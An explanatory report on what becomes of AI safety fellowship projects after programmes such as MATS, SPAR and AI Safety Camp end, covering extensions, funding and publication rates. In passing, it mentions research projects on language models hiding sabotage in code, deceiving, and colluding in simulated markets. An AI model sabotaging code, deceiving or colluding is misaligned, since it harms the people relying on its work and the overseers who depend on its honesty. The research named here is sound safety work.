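# What happens to AI safety fellowship projects after the programme ends

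## What a fellowship project is and how it can end

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A common way into the field is a fellowship, a fixed-length programme in which experienced researchers mentor early-career people through a research project of roughly three months. The project may be an experiment on a language model, a piece of mathematics or a policy paper. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a large full-time fellowship. It reports having supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021 (MATS, 2026). Other programmes are part-time and run entirely online.

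The main phase is the scheduled period in which the whole cohort works. It usually lasts 10 to 14 weeks, which is short for research. On the last day, one project may have a draft paper, while another has a promising graph and a list of experiments still to run. Each project's outcome then depends on whether anyone keeps working on it, and under what arrangement.

### From application to closing presentation

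Full-time fellowships tend to choose the person before the project. MATS applicants submit a general application, then complete interviews, coding assessments, work tests or writing samples, depending on which mentors they want to work with. Mentors work in streams, each with its own research agenda. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, streams and applicants rank each other, and a matching process uses both rankings to produce a single offer.

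Projects take shape in the first weeks, and mentors differ in how much they decide. One joint stream at MATS opens with a session in which dozens of researchers from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations pitch ideas. Fellows try ideas out for about a week and then submit their preferences. From the second week each fellow has a project, and the researcher who pitched it becomes its main mentor. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. Fellows in the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, spend two weeks working out which project would be most valuable and ten weeks carrying it out.

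After that, a fellow at MATS meets the mentor for at least an hour a week and exchanges messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a programme employee who, alongside the mentor, helps with planning, obstacles and deadlines.

About halfway through, the fellow hands in a research plan. MATS asked an earlier cohort to include a threat model (an account of how an AI system could cause harm), a theory of change (how the research would help to prevent that harm) and the work for the remaining weeks. MATS considers it normal for fellows to rethink their initial idea in the early weeks, and lists willingness to abandon an idea as a trait of fellows who do well. The project a fellow presents in week twelve may therefore have little in common with the one they chose in week two.

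The main phase ends with a presentation. At MATS, fellows now present a poster at a symposium for people who work in AI safety; in the earlier cohort they gave a ten-minute talk. Some fellows also write up the state of the project at that point, often as an internal report or a forum post. A poster or write-up can contain real findings, but neither shows whether the project will ever produce something other researchers can use.

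### Three formats

MATS is the clearest example of the full-time, in-person format. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It ran from June to August, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $1,600 a week and covers travel, housing and weekday meals. It has begun to run three cohorts a year, and its first autumn cohort started on 28 September 2026. Selected fellows can stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

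In some full-time programmes, fellows share a project. LASR Labs puts fellows in teams of three or four and organises its 13-week programme around the one paper each team writes and submits.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. People apply to work on a specific proposal written by a mentor, who chooses among the applicants. Mentees spend 5 to 20 hours a week on SPAR and mentors spend 2 to 10. The organisers require regular written reports from mentees. An earlier version of the website described SPAR as a volunteer programme, though projects can now apply for up to $30,000 towards computing and other research costs. Each round ends with an online Demo Day of posters and short talks.

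The spring 2026 round of SPAR ran from 16 February to 16 May and offered more than 130 projects. Fewer may have run, because mentors can turn down all their applicants. Kairos, the organisation behind SPAR, reported 80 projects and 309 mentees for the previous round, in autumn 2025, or nearly four mentees per project.

AI Safety Camp relies on volunteer teams. Anyone with some research experience can propose a project, and the organisers help to improve the plan. If they accept it, the proposer leads the project and recruits a team. A lead may be only a year into a doctorate, so a team need not have a senior researcher above it. The 11th edition ran online from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects, and the organisers expected every participant to work ten hours a week. They had no money for stipends when they invited project leads to apply. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt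 Ellen, one of the organisers, budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for computing in summer 2026.

AI Safety Camp also has a wider range of projects. In its 11th edition, which had 27 projects, one team set out to test how language models collude in simulated markets, another planned a codebase and working paper on permits for large training runs, and a third wanted to start a YouTube channel. A channel or a campaign has a less clear end point than a paper.

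Participants' total hours vary widely between these formats. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480 hours. Someone who works ten hours a week for the 14 weeks of AI Safety Camp's 11th edition puts in 140, and a SPAR mentee's total is between about 65 and 260. A team of four can make up much of the difference, but it has to coordinate people who have jobs or courses and may live many time zones apart.

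The formats also differ in who is left to continue the project. A SPAR mentor has the idea before the mentees arrive, so the mentor can take it up again with other people after they leave. The same is true of the project lead at AI Safety Camp. MATS expects its fellows to grow more independent during the programme, which suggests that the future of a MATS project depends more on what the fellow does next.

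### Extended, completed, carried on, unfinished

Four outcomes cover most of what can happen after the main phase.

An *extended* project is one that a fellow continues in an extension phase, a further period that the programme or a partner pays for. Projects often continue unpaid, and these count as still in progress rather than extended. SPAR lists an optional continuation after the official end date. AI Safety Camp encourages teams that work well together to keep going, though it advises them not to commit at the start to anything beyond the programme.

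A project is *completed* when its results are public in a form others can use, such as a paper, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), a report, a finished forum post or documented code.

A project is *carried into a job or doctorate* when the fellow keeps working on it as part of a new position. A project left behind when the fellow takes a job in AI safety does not count, even though the job is a good outcome for the fellow's career.

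An *unfinished* project is one on which work has stopped without a completed output, even if it produced a draft, slides or an interim post.

These can overlap. Suppose two fellows, Ana and Ben, spend a summer testing whether one language model can spot sabotage that another model has hidden in code. By August they have results for one type of sabotage, and they present a poster. Ana gets a six-month extension. Ben goes back to his physics doctorate and stops working on the project, but remains a co-author. In December Ana posts a preprint on the first type of sabotage and begins work on a second type, which is harder to detect. In February she takes a job at an AI company, where her manager lets her spend a day a week on the project. In May her team's priorities change and she stops working on the project.

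This project was extended, completed, carried into a job, and then dropped. Under the definitions it counts as completed because the preprint exists, and the abandoned work on the second type of sabotage appears nowhere. A project can't be both completed and unfinished, but either kind can also be extended or carried into a job. If Ana had stopped in November, the project would have been both extended and unfinished.

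Real projects are just as untidy. In the 10th edition of AI Safety Camp, from January to April 2025, a team working on detecting deception in language models had a workshop submission ready by mid-February, spent the next two months on further experiments and then started on something new. Another team, of seven people, ran two projects. One produced a study of whether a language model plans its output ahead. The other, on the errors of a popular tool for looking inside models, gave partly inconclusive results, and the team got stuck on one of its methods.

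### Counting people, counting projects, and when to count

It is hard to tell how often each outcome occurs because programmes report their size in different units. MATS gives the number of fellows and mentors, while SPAR and AI Safety Camp lead with the number of projects. Converting between fellows and projects is difficult because most fellows who join the Alignment Research Center's stream at MATS work on several projects, and several names appear on more than one team in the 10th edition of AI Safety Camp.

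Results can differ greatly depending on whether people or projects are counted, so a publication rate means little unless the reader knows which was counted. If a team of twenty publishes a paper and nine fellows working alone publish nothing, 20 of the 29 participants (69%) have a publication, but only one of the ten projects has produced one. A team of twenty is realistic, since one at the 10th AI Safety Camp listed 23 members.

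Programmes mostly count people rather than projects. This makes sense for MATS, which exists to train researchers for the field and uses projects to do so. Its home page first lists the share of alumni who work in AI alignment, transparency and security, then total publications and citations. It doesn't list the number of projects fellows started, so readers can't work out from it how many produced nothing.

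The programme's more detailed evaluations have the same focus. For their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 scholars (as MATS then called its fellows), Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked scholars to rate their mentors, their own progress and the obstacles to their careers. They asked mentors whether each scholar could, for example, write a first-author paper for a top conference. Mentors also rated how strongly they believed that the scholar should receive support to continue research, giving an average of 8.1 out of 10. These are judgements about a person's promise, and a scholar whose project is never published can still score highly. Rocket and colleagues include knowing when to stop or change a line of research among the skills that MATS tries to teach, so by that standard a well-judged decision to drop a project is a success for the programme.

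Career news can also mislead readers about what happened to a project. One mentee quoted on SPAR's website received an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the programme and started the job as the round ended. She doesn't say in her testimonial whether her project, on detecting undesired behaviour, went any further.

The other difficulty is that a short follow-up time, the period between the end of a programme and the counting of its outcomes, misses papers that are still in progress. The organisers of AI Safety Camp collected the outputs of the 10th edition in a post published on 5 September 2025, according to the *AI Safety Camp* listing on the forum LessWrong. This was a little over four months after the camp ended. At that point, one team had a paper under submission at a conference, and the 23-person team reported "intermediate results" and planned to continue. After an earlier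 edition with fourteen teams, the organisers noted that some had published since the camp ended and that most were still working, with fuller write-ups to come.

An extension delays publication further. A fellow with a 12-month extension is still doing the research a year after the main phase, and peer review can add more months. In the invented case, two fellows have no publication when counted in September, and two fellows have one when counted in January. Comparisons between programmes are misleading for the same reason if one programme counts publications after four months and the other after eighteen.

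Waiting longer also has a drawback. The cohorts with the longest follow-up are the oldest, and they come from smaller programmes than the present ones. MATS had 63 scholars in winter 2023–24, about half the number of fellows it took in summer 2026. Running totals do not solve the problem either, because they combine late work from old cohorts with early work from new ones. MATS counted more than 160 papers by its fellows in January 2026 and more than 215 research publications later that year, and the increase may include both kinds of work.

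## How extension phases work

In the MATS extension, selected fellows continue their projects. In spring 2024 it lasted four months and fellows had to find their own funding. In 2026 it lasts 6 to 12 months and MATS arranges the funding. MATS numbers each extension by adding ".1" to the cohort's number, so the fifth cohort's extension, which ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, is MATS 5.1.

In its retrospective on 5.1, MATS reports that almost all the fellows stayed on because they were excited about their research. They had begun to build momentum in the ten-week main phase but were still far from publishable results. Fellows called the main phase a "melting pot of ideas", in which they got to know the field and started a project. In the extension they finished their experiments and turned the results into papers. Many said the extension is often the only part of MATS in which fellows produce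 work that outsiders can assess.

### Getting a place

Fellows apply towards the end of the main phase. MATS looks for a strong research project and an endorsement from the fellow's mentor, and considers other information it has about the fellow.

The mentor's opinion matters a great deal in extension decisions. In an older FAQ, MATS said that its executive team would ask for the mentor's endorsement and usually defer to it, and that outside funders would probably do the same. This makes sense, because the mentor has watched the fellow work for ten weeks or more. However, Rocket, Gil and colleagues noted in their retrospective on the summer 2023 cohort that fellows can be reluctant to admit difficulties to a mentor who will help decide whether they stay. A fellow whose experiments stall in week eight may therefore not ask for advice when it would help most.

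The other main piece of evidence is the mid-programme research plan. In summer 2023, seven alumni and one employee graded the plans, which averaged 74 out of 100. Fellows tended to do better on the plan for the research itself than on the threat model and theory of change. The grades did not always reflect a fellow's best effort. Some fellows neglected the plan because they did not want an extension or already had funding, and some mentors told their fellows to get on with the research instead.

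Ten alumni graded the plans of the winter 2023–24 cohort. Rocket and colleagues list these grades as one of three criteria for admission to the extension, but write that the grades informed decisions only occasionally. The plan seems to have counted for more by summer 2025. MATS told applicants to that cohort that its decisions rested largely on mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan, in which neither the reviewer nor the fellow knows who the other is. The review gives MATS an opinion that doesn't depend on the mentor, but the plan dates from the halfway point, when a fellow may have few results and may still change direction.

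Some fellows go through selection again. According to MATS's job advertisement *Extension Program Manager* (2026), the person hired will coordinate reviewers for the move from the main phase to the extension and for "further extensions".

### Who pays

MATS's third criterion in 2023 and 2024 was whether fellows had secured outside funding. This typically came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants for early-stage projects, or Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder. MATS also valued these grants as an outside judgement that the research was worth funding.

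One fellow received $52,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for six months of work on two projects, according to Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension*, a copy of the grant record. One project was on latent adversarial training, which aims to make a model more robust by disturbing its internal activity while it trains. The record is dated January 2024, the month the main phase began, so this fellow seems to have looked for funding very early.

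Fellows spent part of an already short main phase applying for grants. Many reused sections of their research plans, and a Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker held a workshop on how the fund made decisions. Even so, fellows reported that funding became a bigger obstacle to their careers over the winter 2023–24 programme, while most other obstacles shrank. Two of the 50 fellows who applied for that programme's extension were still waiting for an answer when Rocket and colleagues wrote their retrospective.

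MATS now arranges funding for a stipend, housing and computing. Its announcement of the autumn 2026 cohort lists $7,680 a month for the fellow and $8,000 a month for computing. For comparison, fellows in the winter 2023–24 main phase received $4,800 a month. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, set the same rate that winter for its own programmes, including the Astra Fellowship.

The exact date of the change is unclear. MATS described the extension as fully funded when it invited applications for summer 2026, with a January 2026 deadline. The older FAQ, which MATS had updated for the winter 2026 cohort, still had an instruction for fellows to secure their own funding midway through the programme. It also contained dates left over from summer 2025, so the instruction may have been out of date too.

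MATS's current FAQ does not name who funds the extension. Open Philanthropy, one of the programme's funders, recommended about $3.4 million for the sixth and seventh cohorts, and later another $2.3 million for research projects by the winter 2024–25 cohort (*MATS Research*, 2024). Some of the extension money may therefore come from a funder that fellows used to apply to individually. If so, fellows no longer need to write a separate grant application, but MATS no longer gets the funder's separate assessment of each project.

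The Long-Term Future Fund has closed and no longer accepts applications or donations (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), an outgoing manager explains that other funders now make many grants in the same area, including to people changing career, and that the managers had other valuable things to do with their time. Some of the fund's grants, such as those to individuals, had also been legally complex for the charity that housed it.

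About $3.7 million was left. The managers plan to spend three-quarters of it on existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through a new funding platform called Lightcone Commons. The rest goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Its head, Lundin, expects most grants to be below $150,000 and wants to let individuals apply at any time (Lundin, 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

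The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund would have been a serious problem for MATS fellows in 2024, but it matters much less now because the extension has outgrown the fund. At the 2026 rates, six months of stipends for 75 fellows come to about $3.5 million, and computing could cost as much again. The fund gave away just under $35 million in total between 2017 and 2026.

### How many fellows continue

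MATS says that it has accepted about 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts. The share of fellows who continue is lower because some never apply. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 50 of the 63 fellows applied and MATS accepted 36, which is 72% of applicants and 57% of all fellows.

MATS has not always distinguished the share of fellows who receive an extension from the share of applicants who do. It wrote in its announcement for autumn 2026 that over 80% "of fellows" receive one. In its announcement for winter 2027, it gave the figure as more than 80% of candidates who apply, which agrees with the current FAQ. The autumn wording is probably a mistake, since MATS had put the share of fellows who continue at approximately 75% a few months earlier.

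The best recent count is for the summer 2025 cohort. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows, and MATS reported that 75 of them were continuing in a six-month extension.

| Main phase | Fellows | Applied for extension | Accepted or continuing | Share of applicants | Share of all fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57% |
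| Summer 2025 | 98 | not published | 75 | not published | 77% |

The share of fellows who continue has almost doubled since 2023, while the acceptance rate has hardly moved. Most of the growth must therefore come from a larger share of fellows applying. In summer 2023, 55% of fellows applied, and 79% did the following winter. If MATS accepted 80% of applicants in summer 2025, about 94 of the 98 fellows must have applied, though this estimate is rough because the 80% is a rounded figure for several cohorts. It suggests that applying is now the norm, perhaps because a longer extension with less fundraising is more attractive.

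A high acceptance rate can also hide earlier selection. Fellows who know their mentor won't endorse their project have little reason to apply, and those who don't apply aren't counted as rejections. In summer 2025, 23 fellows did not continue. Some may have had a job or a doctorate waiting, and others may have wanted an extension and failed to get one. The published figures do not separate these groups.

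### Working through the extension

The extension usually begins about two weeks after the main phase ends. The gap was similar in 2024, though fellows could choose to start later. Extensions have become longer. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, the extension still lasted about four months for the cohort that began in January 2025. MATS offered the summer 2025 cohort 6 to 12 months. Including the main phase, a fellow in MATS 5.1 had roughly six months for a project, while a fellow from summer 2026 can have between nine and fifteen.

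The extra time matters because fellows often work to conference deadlines. In 2024, many planned around the 22 May deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the 29 May deadline for a workshop on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). A fellow who started an extension on 1 April had just over seven weeks to turn results from the main phase into a NeurIPS submission. In a 12-month extension, a fellow who misses one deadline can aim for another.

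#### Place of work

MATS has traditionally run the extension from London. About 16 of the 36 fellows in 5.1 worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Four worked from an office in Berkeley and the rest worked remotely. As the extension was starting, Rocket and colleagues wrote that they expected about 20 in London.

Immigration rules explain part of this pattern. Fellows could get a visa for up to six months of independent research in the UK, while non-citizens could typically stay in the US for no more than three. Most remote fellows said they chose to work remotely because of visas or personal reasons. Of the fellows who signed up for the London office, 17% went there rarely or never.

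In 2026 MATS encourages fellows to work from Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C., and coordinates their office space. A fellow who wants to work remotely needs their mentor's endorsement.

#### Less mentoring

Mentors usually spend less time with fellows during the extension. This is partly deliberate, because MATS wants fellows to become independent, but it can be a shock. Former fellows advised their successors to discuss in advance how much support to expect and to plan for a mentor's absence. They also recommended finding collaborators early and having a clear work schedule before the extension starts.

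Most fellows liked the freedom of having fewer events and commitments to interrupt their research. Some felt isolated, or missed the energy of working alongside the whole cohort. The remote fellows, nearly half of the group, had the least contact with others, and several of the suggestions MATS collected were about including them in regular discussions.

Mentoring varies by mentor in the extension phase, as it does in the main phase. MATS says that fellows in the joint stream with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research frequently receive funding and continued mentoring to finish their projects, usually with a paper on which they are first or joint first author.

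#### Research management

Research managers provide some of the support that mentors don't, and MATS first tried the role during an extension. Before that, fellows could book coaching sessions on planning, productivity and careers. In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 fellows booked at least one session, but ten fellows used half of the hours.

In the extension that followed, a MATS coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, a mentor, replaced these optional sessions with a compulsory weekly meeting for each of Perez's fellows. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what the main obstacles were, how much computing the fellow needed and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez. Perez received a written summary every week and said these notes gave him almost all of the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS adopted the model for the next cohort.

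Before the change, coaches did not share what fellows told them with anyone who would assess the fellows, including their mentors. A research manager's job includes telling the mentor how the project is going, though MATS planned to do this with the fellow's consent. As a result, mentors hear about problems sooner, but fellows lose a place to raise them in confidence.

By 5.1, MATS offered research management to every fellow by default. The London team grew to two full-time staff, who met fellows weekly and helped with papers for conference deadlines. Fellows found research management more helpful than in the main phase, largely because they saw less of their mentors and had to manage more on their own. In the winter 2023–24 main phase, the median fellow estimated that they got 10% more work done because of research management, but MATS gives no estimate for the extension.

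Some fellows got less out of it. Junior fellows who had rarely worked with a manager were unsure what to ask for, and others wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody fell "through the cracks". MATS concluded that its managers should give more direct guidance on project management, with milestones tied to conference deadlines, because fellows tended to concentrate on hands-on tasks. It also admitted missing a chance to introduce some new fellows to the person whose research they were extending.

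The extension is now too big to run informally. Recent cohorts have had 70 to 80 fellows, about twice as many as in cohort 5.1, and in May 2026 MATS was hiring two programme managers for it. They will run the programme overall, while research managers remain responsible for the relationship with each fellow.

#### The end

In 2024 the extension had little formal structure, and MATS was considering whether to add start and end events. Fellows filled in a survey about their plans and then left. MATS later decided it should have done more to prepare them, particularly through career coaching. Its programme managers now run a formal process for fellows who are leaving. Fellows whose projects need more time can apply for a further extension.

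### What the fellows of spring 2024 produced

Near the end of the 5.1 extension, 16 of its 36 fellows answered a MATS survey. Most of the 16 were based in London. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 fellows about their research and careers. It also drew on conversations with its staff. MATS acknowledges that the fellows who replied may differ from those who did not.

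Nobody dropped out, and all the fellows worked full-time. This is probably the most reliable finding, since MATS would know if a fellow had left even without a survey response.

When fellows compared their output with their initial goals, equal shares rated it below, at and above their expectations. These ratings depend on the goals as well as the output. A fellow who hoped for a major result might be disappointed by a modest paper that would delight someone who expected only a forum post. A few fellows had also struggled with motivation or productivity, though none reported a major problem with the programme.

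About 75% of fellows published their research in some form. MATS counted papers, forum posts and code, so the figure includes work that no reviewer had checked.

MATS is inconsistent about how many fellows got through peer review. In its summary it writes that 75% of fellows published in some form, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference". That works out at 57% of 75%, or about 43% of all fellows. Later in the same retrospective it states that around 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. For 36 fellows, the difference is between about 15 people and about 20. (Confusingly, 57% is also the share of the winter 2023–24 cohort that went on to the extension.)

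MATS does not say how many people the percentages describe. They may cover only the 18 people in the follow-up, although 75% of 18 is not a whole number. If 14 of those 18 had published something, the share for all 36 fellows could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the others had published, to 89%, if all of them had. The true figure is probably not at either extreme, but fellows who had published may well have been more willing to reply.

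MATS collected the results up to early December 2024, late enough to include decisions on papers fellows submitted in May, but perhaps not on those submitted in the autumn.

In its 2026 job advertisement, MATS makes the stronger claim that fellows typically have at least one publication at a major machine learning conference by the end of the extension, but it gives no count. If 43% is the right figure for 5.1, most fellows in that group had no such publication even five months after their extension ended. Longer extensions may explain the difference, but an advertisement is weak evidence for that. The 2024 results also don't show how many fellows would have published without an extension, because MATS selected fellows for extensions partly on the strength of their projects.

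### Continuing without an extension

SPAR's optional continuation is much simpler than a MATS extension. Mentees don't compete for places, but the continuation depends on them and their mentor finding time for it. A six-month MATS extension at 40 hours a week comes to about 1,040 hours, which would take a SPAR mentee two years at ten hours a week.

Informal continuations also depend more on the mentor. A MATS mentor can step back because the fellow is working on the project full-time. In an informal continuation, the mentor may be the only person who knows the whole project, and has to keep finding a few hours a week for it after the round ends. If the mentor gets busy, the mentees have no research manager to turn to.

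People who leave a fellowship without an extension can apply for a grant to continue their work. The Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons both accept individuals, and Lightcone Commons expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. These funders may not be looking for unfinished fellowship projects, though. Lundin argues that the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants for developing people but lacks new organisations. An applicant who wants six months to finish a paper will be competing with people who want to start organisations.

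## How often projects are published, with and without an extension

Most MATS fellows publish something even if they leave after the main phase. In the fifth to eighth cohorts (winter 2023–24 to summer 2025), 59% of fellows who had no extension have at least one publication, compared with 75% of those who had an extension. Overall, 203 of the 295 fellows (69%) have at least one.

### The publication tracker

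MATS tracks how many papers each former fellow has published and how often other researchers have cited them. The totals for each cohort appear in *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of a set of 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026, of how the programme selects its fellows (MATS, 2026).

The set has no named author and sits on a page outside MATS's own website, though it uses application records and mentor evaluations that only MATS would have. It is a working document with small errors. One table has 12 published fellows in the ninth cohort and another has 13, and the seventh cohort's count also differs by one. According to the text, alumni mostly say MATS helped them through connections and a stronger CV, but research skills come first in the table above it. These errors don't change the overall picture, but the figures deserve less trust than those in a checked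 publication.

MATS's own site gives only running totals on its home page, including more than 17,000 citations. The publication totals are hard to compare over time because the label keeps changing. In autumn 2025 MATS counted more than 115 papers on the preprint server arXiv. By January 2026 it was counting "research papers", and later that year "research publications", so some of the growth may come from counting more kinds of work.

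The table below counts fellows, not projects. The tracker gives the numbers of published and listed fellows, and the gaps and the last column are calculated from those numbers.

| Cohort | Published, no extension | Published, with extension | Gap in points | Extended share of listed fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 | 49% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 | 44% |
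| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 10 | 63% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 15 | 78% |
| 5 to 8 together | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) | 15 | 61% |
| 9 (winter 2026), whole cohort | 12 of 87 (14%) | none yet | | |

A publication here probably means a paper, since the tracker holds paper and citation counts. If so, a fellow who completed a project with a good forum post or a well-documented codebase counts as unpublished, while a fellow whose project produced nothing counts as published if they wrote a paper about something else. These errors work in opposite directions, and the tracker data don't show which is larger.

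### Whether the rows separate the two groups

The tracker has separate rows for each cohort's main phase and extension, such as 8.0 and 8.1. MATS lists each fellow under their latest cohort, so someone who did the main phase in summer 2025 and then an extension appears only under 8.1. The 8.0 row should therefore contain the fellows who did not extend. This is not stated explicitly in the analysis, but several other figures support it.

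The 8.1 row has 75 fellows, the number that MATS announced were continuing after summer 2025. In winter 2023–24, 36 of 63 fellows went on to the extension and 27 did not, close to the 26 in the 5.0 row. The 9.0 row has 87 fellows, the whole cohort according to MATS (2026), as expected if no one had yet moved to a 9.1 row.

The number of entries fits too. The tracker has 584 entries, 202 more than the number of fellows in the table (382). If every extended fellow has one entry for the main phase and another for the extension, that explains 179 of the extra entries. The other 23 may belong to people who came back for a later cohort. They make the comparison slightly less accurate, because a fellow who did an extension in 2024 and returned for the main phase in 2025 could count as someone without an extension.

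A bigger problem is that some fellows are missing from the tracker. It lists 96 of the 98 fellows from MATS's summer 2025 cohort and 73 of the 77 whom MATS accepted for winter 2024–25, but only 51 of the 63 from winter 2023–24. Of the 12 missing from that cohort, 11 were in the extension, where the tracker lists 25 of 36 fellows. The sixth cohort may have a similar gap. The tracker lists 75 fellows, but there were probably around 90, because mentors completed 95 evaluations and the number of evaluations was close to the number of fellows in the next three cohorts.

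The 12 fellows missing from the tracker for MATS's Winter 2024 cohort may be mostly people who did not publish. MATS's page for the cohort lists 19 papers with 32 different fellows as co-authors, and the tracker has 33 published fellows, so the missing 12 probably add few publications. If they added none, 33 of all 63 fellows published, or 52%, compared with 65% of the 51 in the tracker. The two sources may share a database, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

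If none of the 11 missing extended fellows published, the publication rate for extended fellows in cohort 5.1 falls from 76% to 53%, and the gap between them and the cohort's other fellows disappears. The gap for the four cohorts combined shrinks from 15 points to 11.

The missing people also distort the last column of the table, which gives the extended share for winter 2023–24 as 49% when it was really 57%. It is therefore unclear whether the 44% for summer 2024 reflects a real dip, but the later rise to 63% and then 78% is clear enough. The group without an extension is now a small minority, so comparisons with it are less reliable each year.

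### Why the gap doesn't show that extensions cause publication

With 179 fellows in one group and 116 in the other, a gap of 15 points could be partly luck. A rough 95% interval is 4 to 26 points. The gap is in the same direction in all four cohorts, but it is large enough to rule out chance on its own only in the sixth.

Pooling the cohorts probably understates the gap. The eighth cohort, which has had the least time to publish, accounts for 42% of the extended fellows and 18% of the others. The gap averages about 20 points when calculated separately for each of the four cohorts.

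Even a precise estimate of the gap in publication rates would not measure the effect of an extension, because MATS chooses who gets one. A project that impresses a mentor and a reviewer in week ten is more likely to become a paper whether or not it gets more funding. Fellows whose experiments have failed also have less reason to apply for another six months.

An invented example shows how much this could explain. Suppose a cohort has 100 fellows. Half have promising projects and a 90% chance of publishing, and the other half have a 50% chance, whether or not they get an extension. MATS gives extensions to 40 fellows from the promising half and 20 from the rest. Of the 60 extended fellows, 46 publish, which is 77%. Of the other 40, 24 publish, which is 60%. The cohort's overall rate is 70%. These rates are close to the real ones, even though the extension has no effect in the example.

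The bias runs in both directions. Some fellows without an extension turned it down, or never applied, because they had a job or a doctorate waiting. They may be among the strongest researchers in the cohort and may publish plenty in their new positions. A few may have joined companies that publish little. The tracker lists all of them in the same row as fellows whose applications MATS rejected.

Also, a fellow who has published a paper may not have published their fellowship project. The fifth cohort's page lists one fellow as a co-author of three papers, on proofs about model performance, flaws in reward learning and a benchmark for interpretability methods. At most one or two of these can be the project the fellow presented at the end of the main phase. Ten of the 19 papers have more than one fellow as an author, so the 32 published fellows account for far fewer than 32 completed projects.

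Citation counts differ less between the two groups than publication rates do. In the fifth cohort, fellows with an extension average 46 citations and the others 42. In the sixth, the averages are 38 and 33. A few papers can strongly affect these averages. One paper, on whether language models favour their own writing, has 449 of the roughly 1,240 citations on the fifth cohort's page, where the median paper has 20.

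#### What would isolate the effect

A fairer test would compare applicants MATS narrowly accepted for the extension with those it narrowly rejected. Suppose reviewers score each research plan and MATS accepts everyone above 65. Projects scoring 64 and 66 are about equally promising, so a consistent difference in publication rates between applicants just above and just below the cutoff would be mostly due to the extension. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. MATS has reviewers' assessments and a publication tracker, so it may already have most of the data.

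It has too few rejected applicants, though. In winter 2023–24, 14 applicants did not get a place, and at an 80% acceptance rate a cohort of 100 fellows would produce at most 20 rejected applicants. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 people in each group. Even with three cohorts a year, collecting that many rejected applicants would take at least two and a half years, and only those near the threshold would be useful. The mentor's endorsement can't be used to find near misses, because a fellow either has it or doesn't.

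MATS could instead hold a lottery for the last few places. This would solve the endorsement problem but involve even fewer people in each cohort.

Comparing whole cohorts avoids the selection problem, since it doesn't matter who within a cohort got an extension. The share of fellows with an extension rose from 57% in winter 2023–24 to 77% in summer 2025. But if an extension raises a fellow's chance of publishing by 15 percentage points, this 20-point increase would raise the cohort's publication rate by only 3 points. That would be too small to distinguish from the effects of differences in mentors, topics and the tracker's coverage.

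### How long publication takes

MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* attributes the apparent decline in publication rates largely to how long each cohort had to publish. Sixth-cohort fellows had about two years, while ninth-cohort fellows had about six months.

The ninth MATS cohort seems to have had less than six months to publish. Its closing symposium was on 28 March 2026, six weeks before the analysis. Even counting from the start of a 12-week main phase, fellows had about four months. The 14% is therefore close to the share of fellows who have a publication when they leave the programme.

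Some of those publications probably did not come from the ninth cohort's projects. Its fellows already average 2.2 citations, while eighth-cohort fellows without an extension average 0.9, despite having had seven more months to be cited. A single paper that was cited quickly could explain the gap. The ninth cohort's average may also include papers that fellows wrote before MATS or in an earlier MATS cohort, since the tracker moves returning fellows to their latest cohort.

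Combining the two rows for each cohort gives a rough picture of how publication builds up over time. About eight and a half months after the eighth cohort's main phase, 59% of its listed fellows had published. The figure is 77% for the seventh cohort after a little over a year, and 76% for the sixth after nearly two years. The fifth cohort has had the most time, about two years and two months, but only 65% of its listed fellows have published.

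These figures come from different people at different points rather than one group followed over time, so they only suggest that most fellows who publish do so within about 14 months of the main phase. A count after six weeks or even six months would miss many of them. The rate for the eighth cohort should still rise, because fellows with a six-month extension finished it only about two months before the count, and those with a 12-month extension were still working.

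Publication dates would settle this, but the tracker's totals don't include them. On the fifth cohort's page, most papers have the same date in August 2026, which is long after they came out.

### What alumni report

Before the tracker figures, the main source on publications was a survey MATS ran in early to mid-2024 of alumni from the first four cohorts, winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post (45%).

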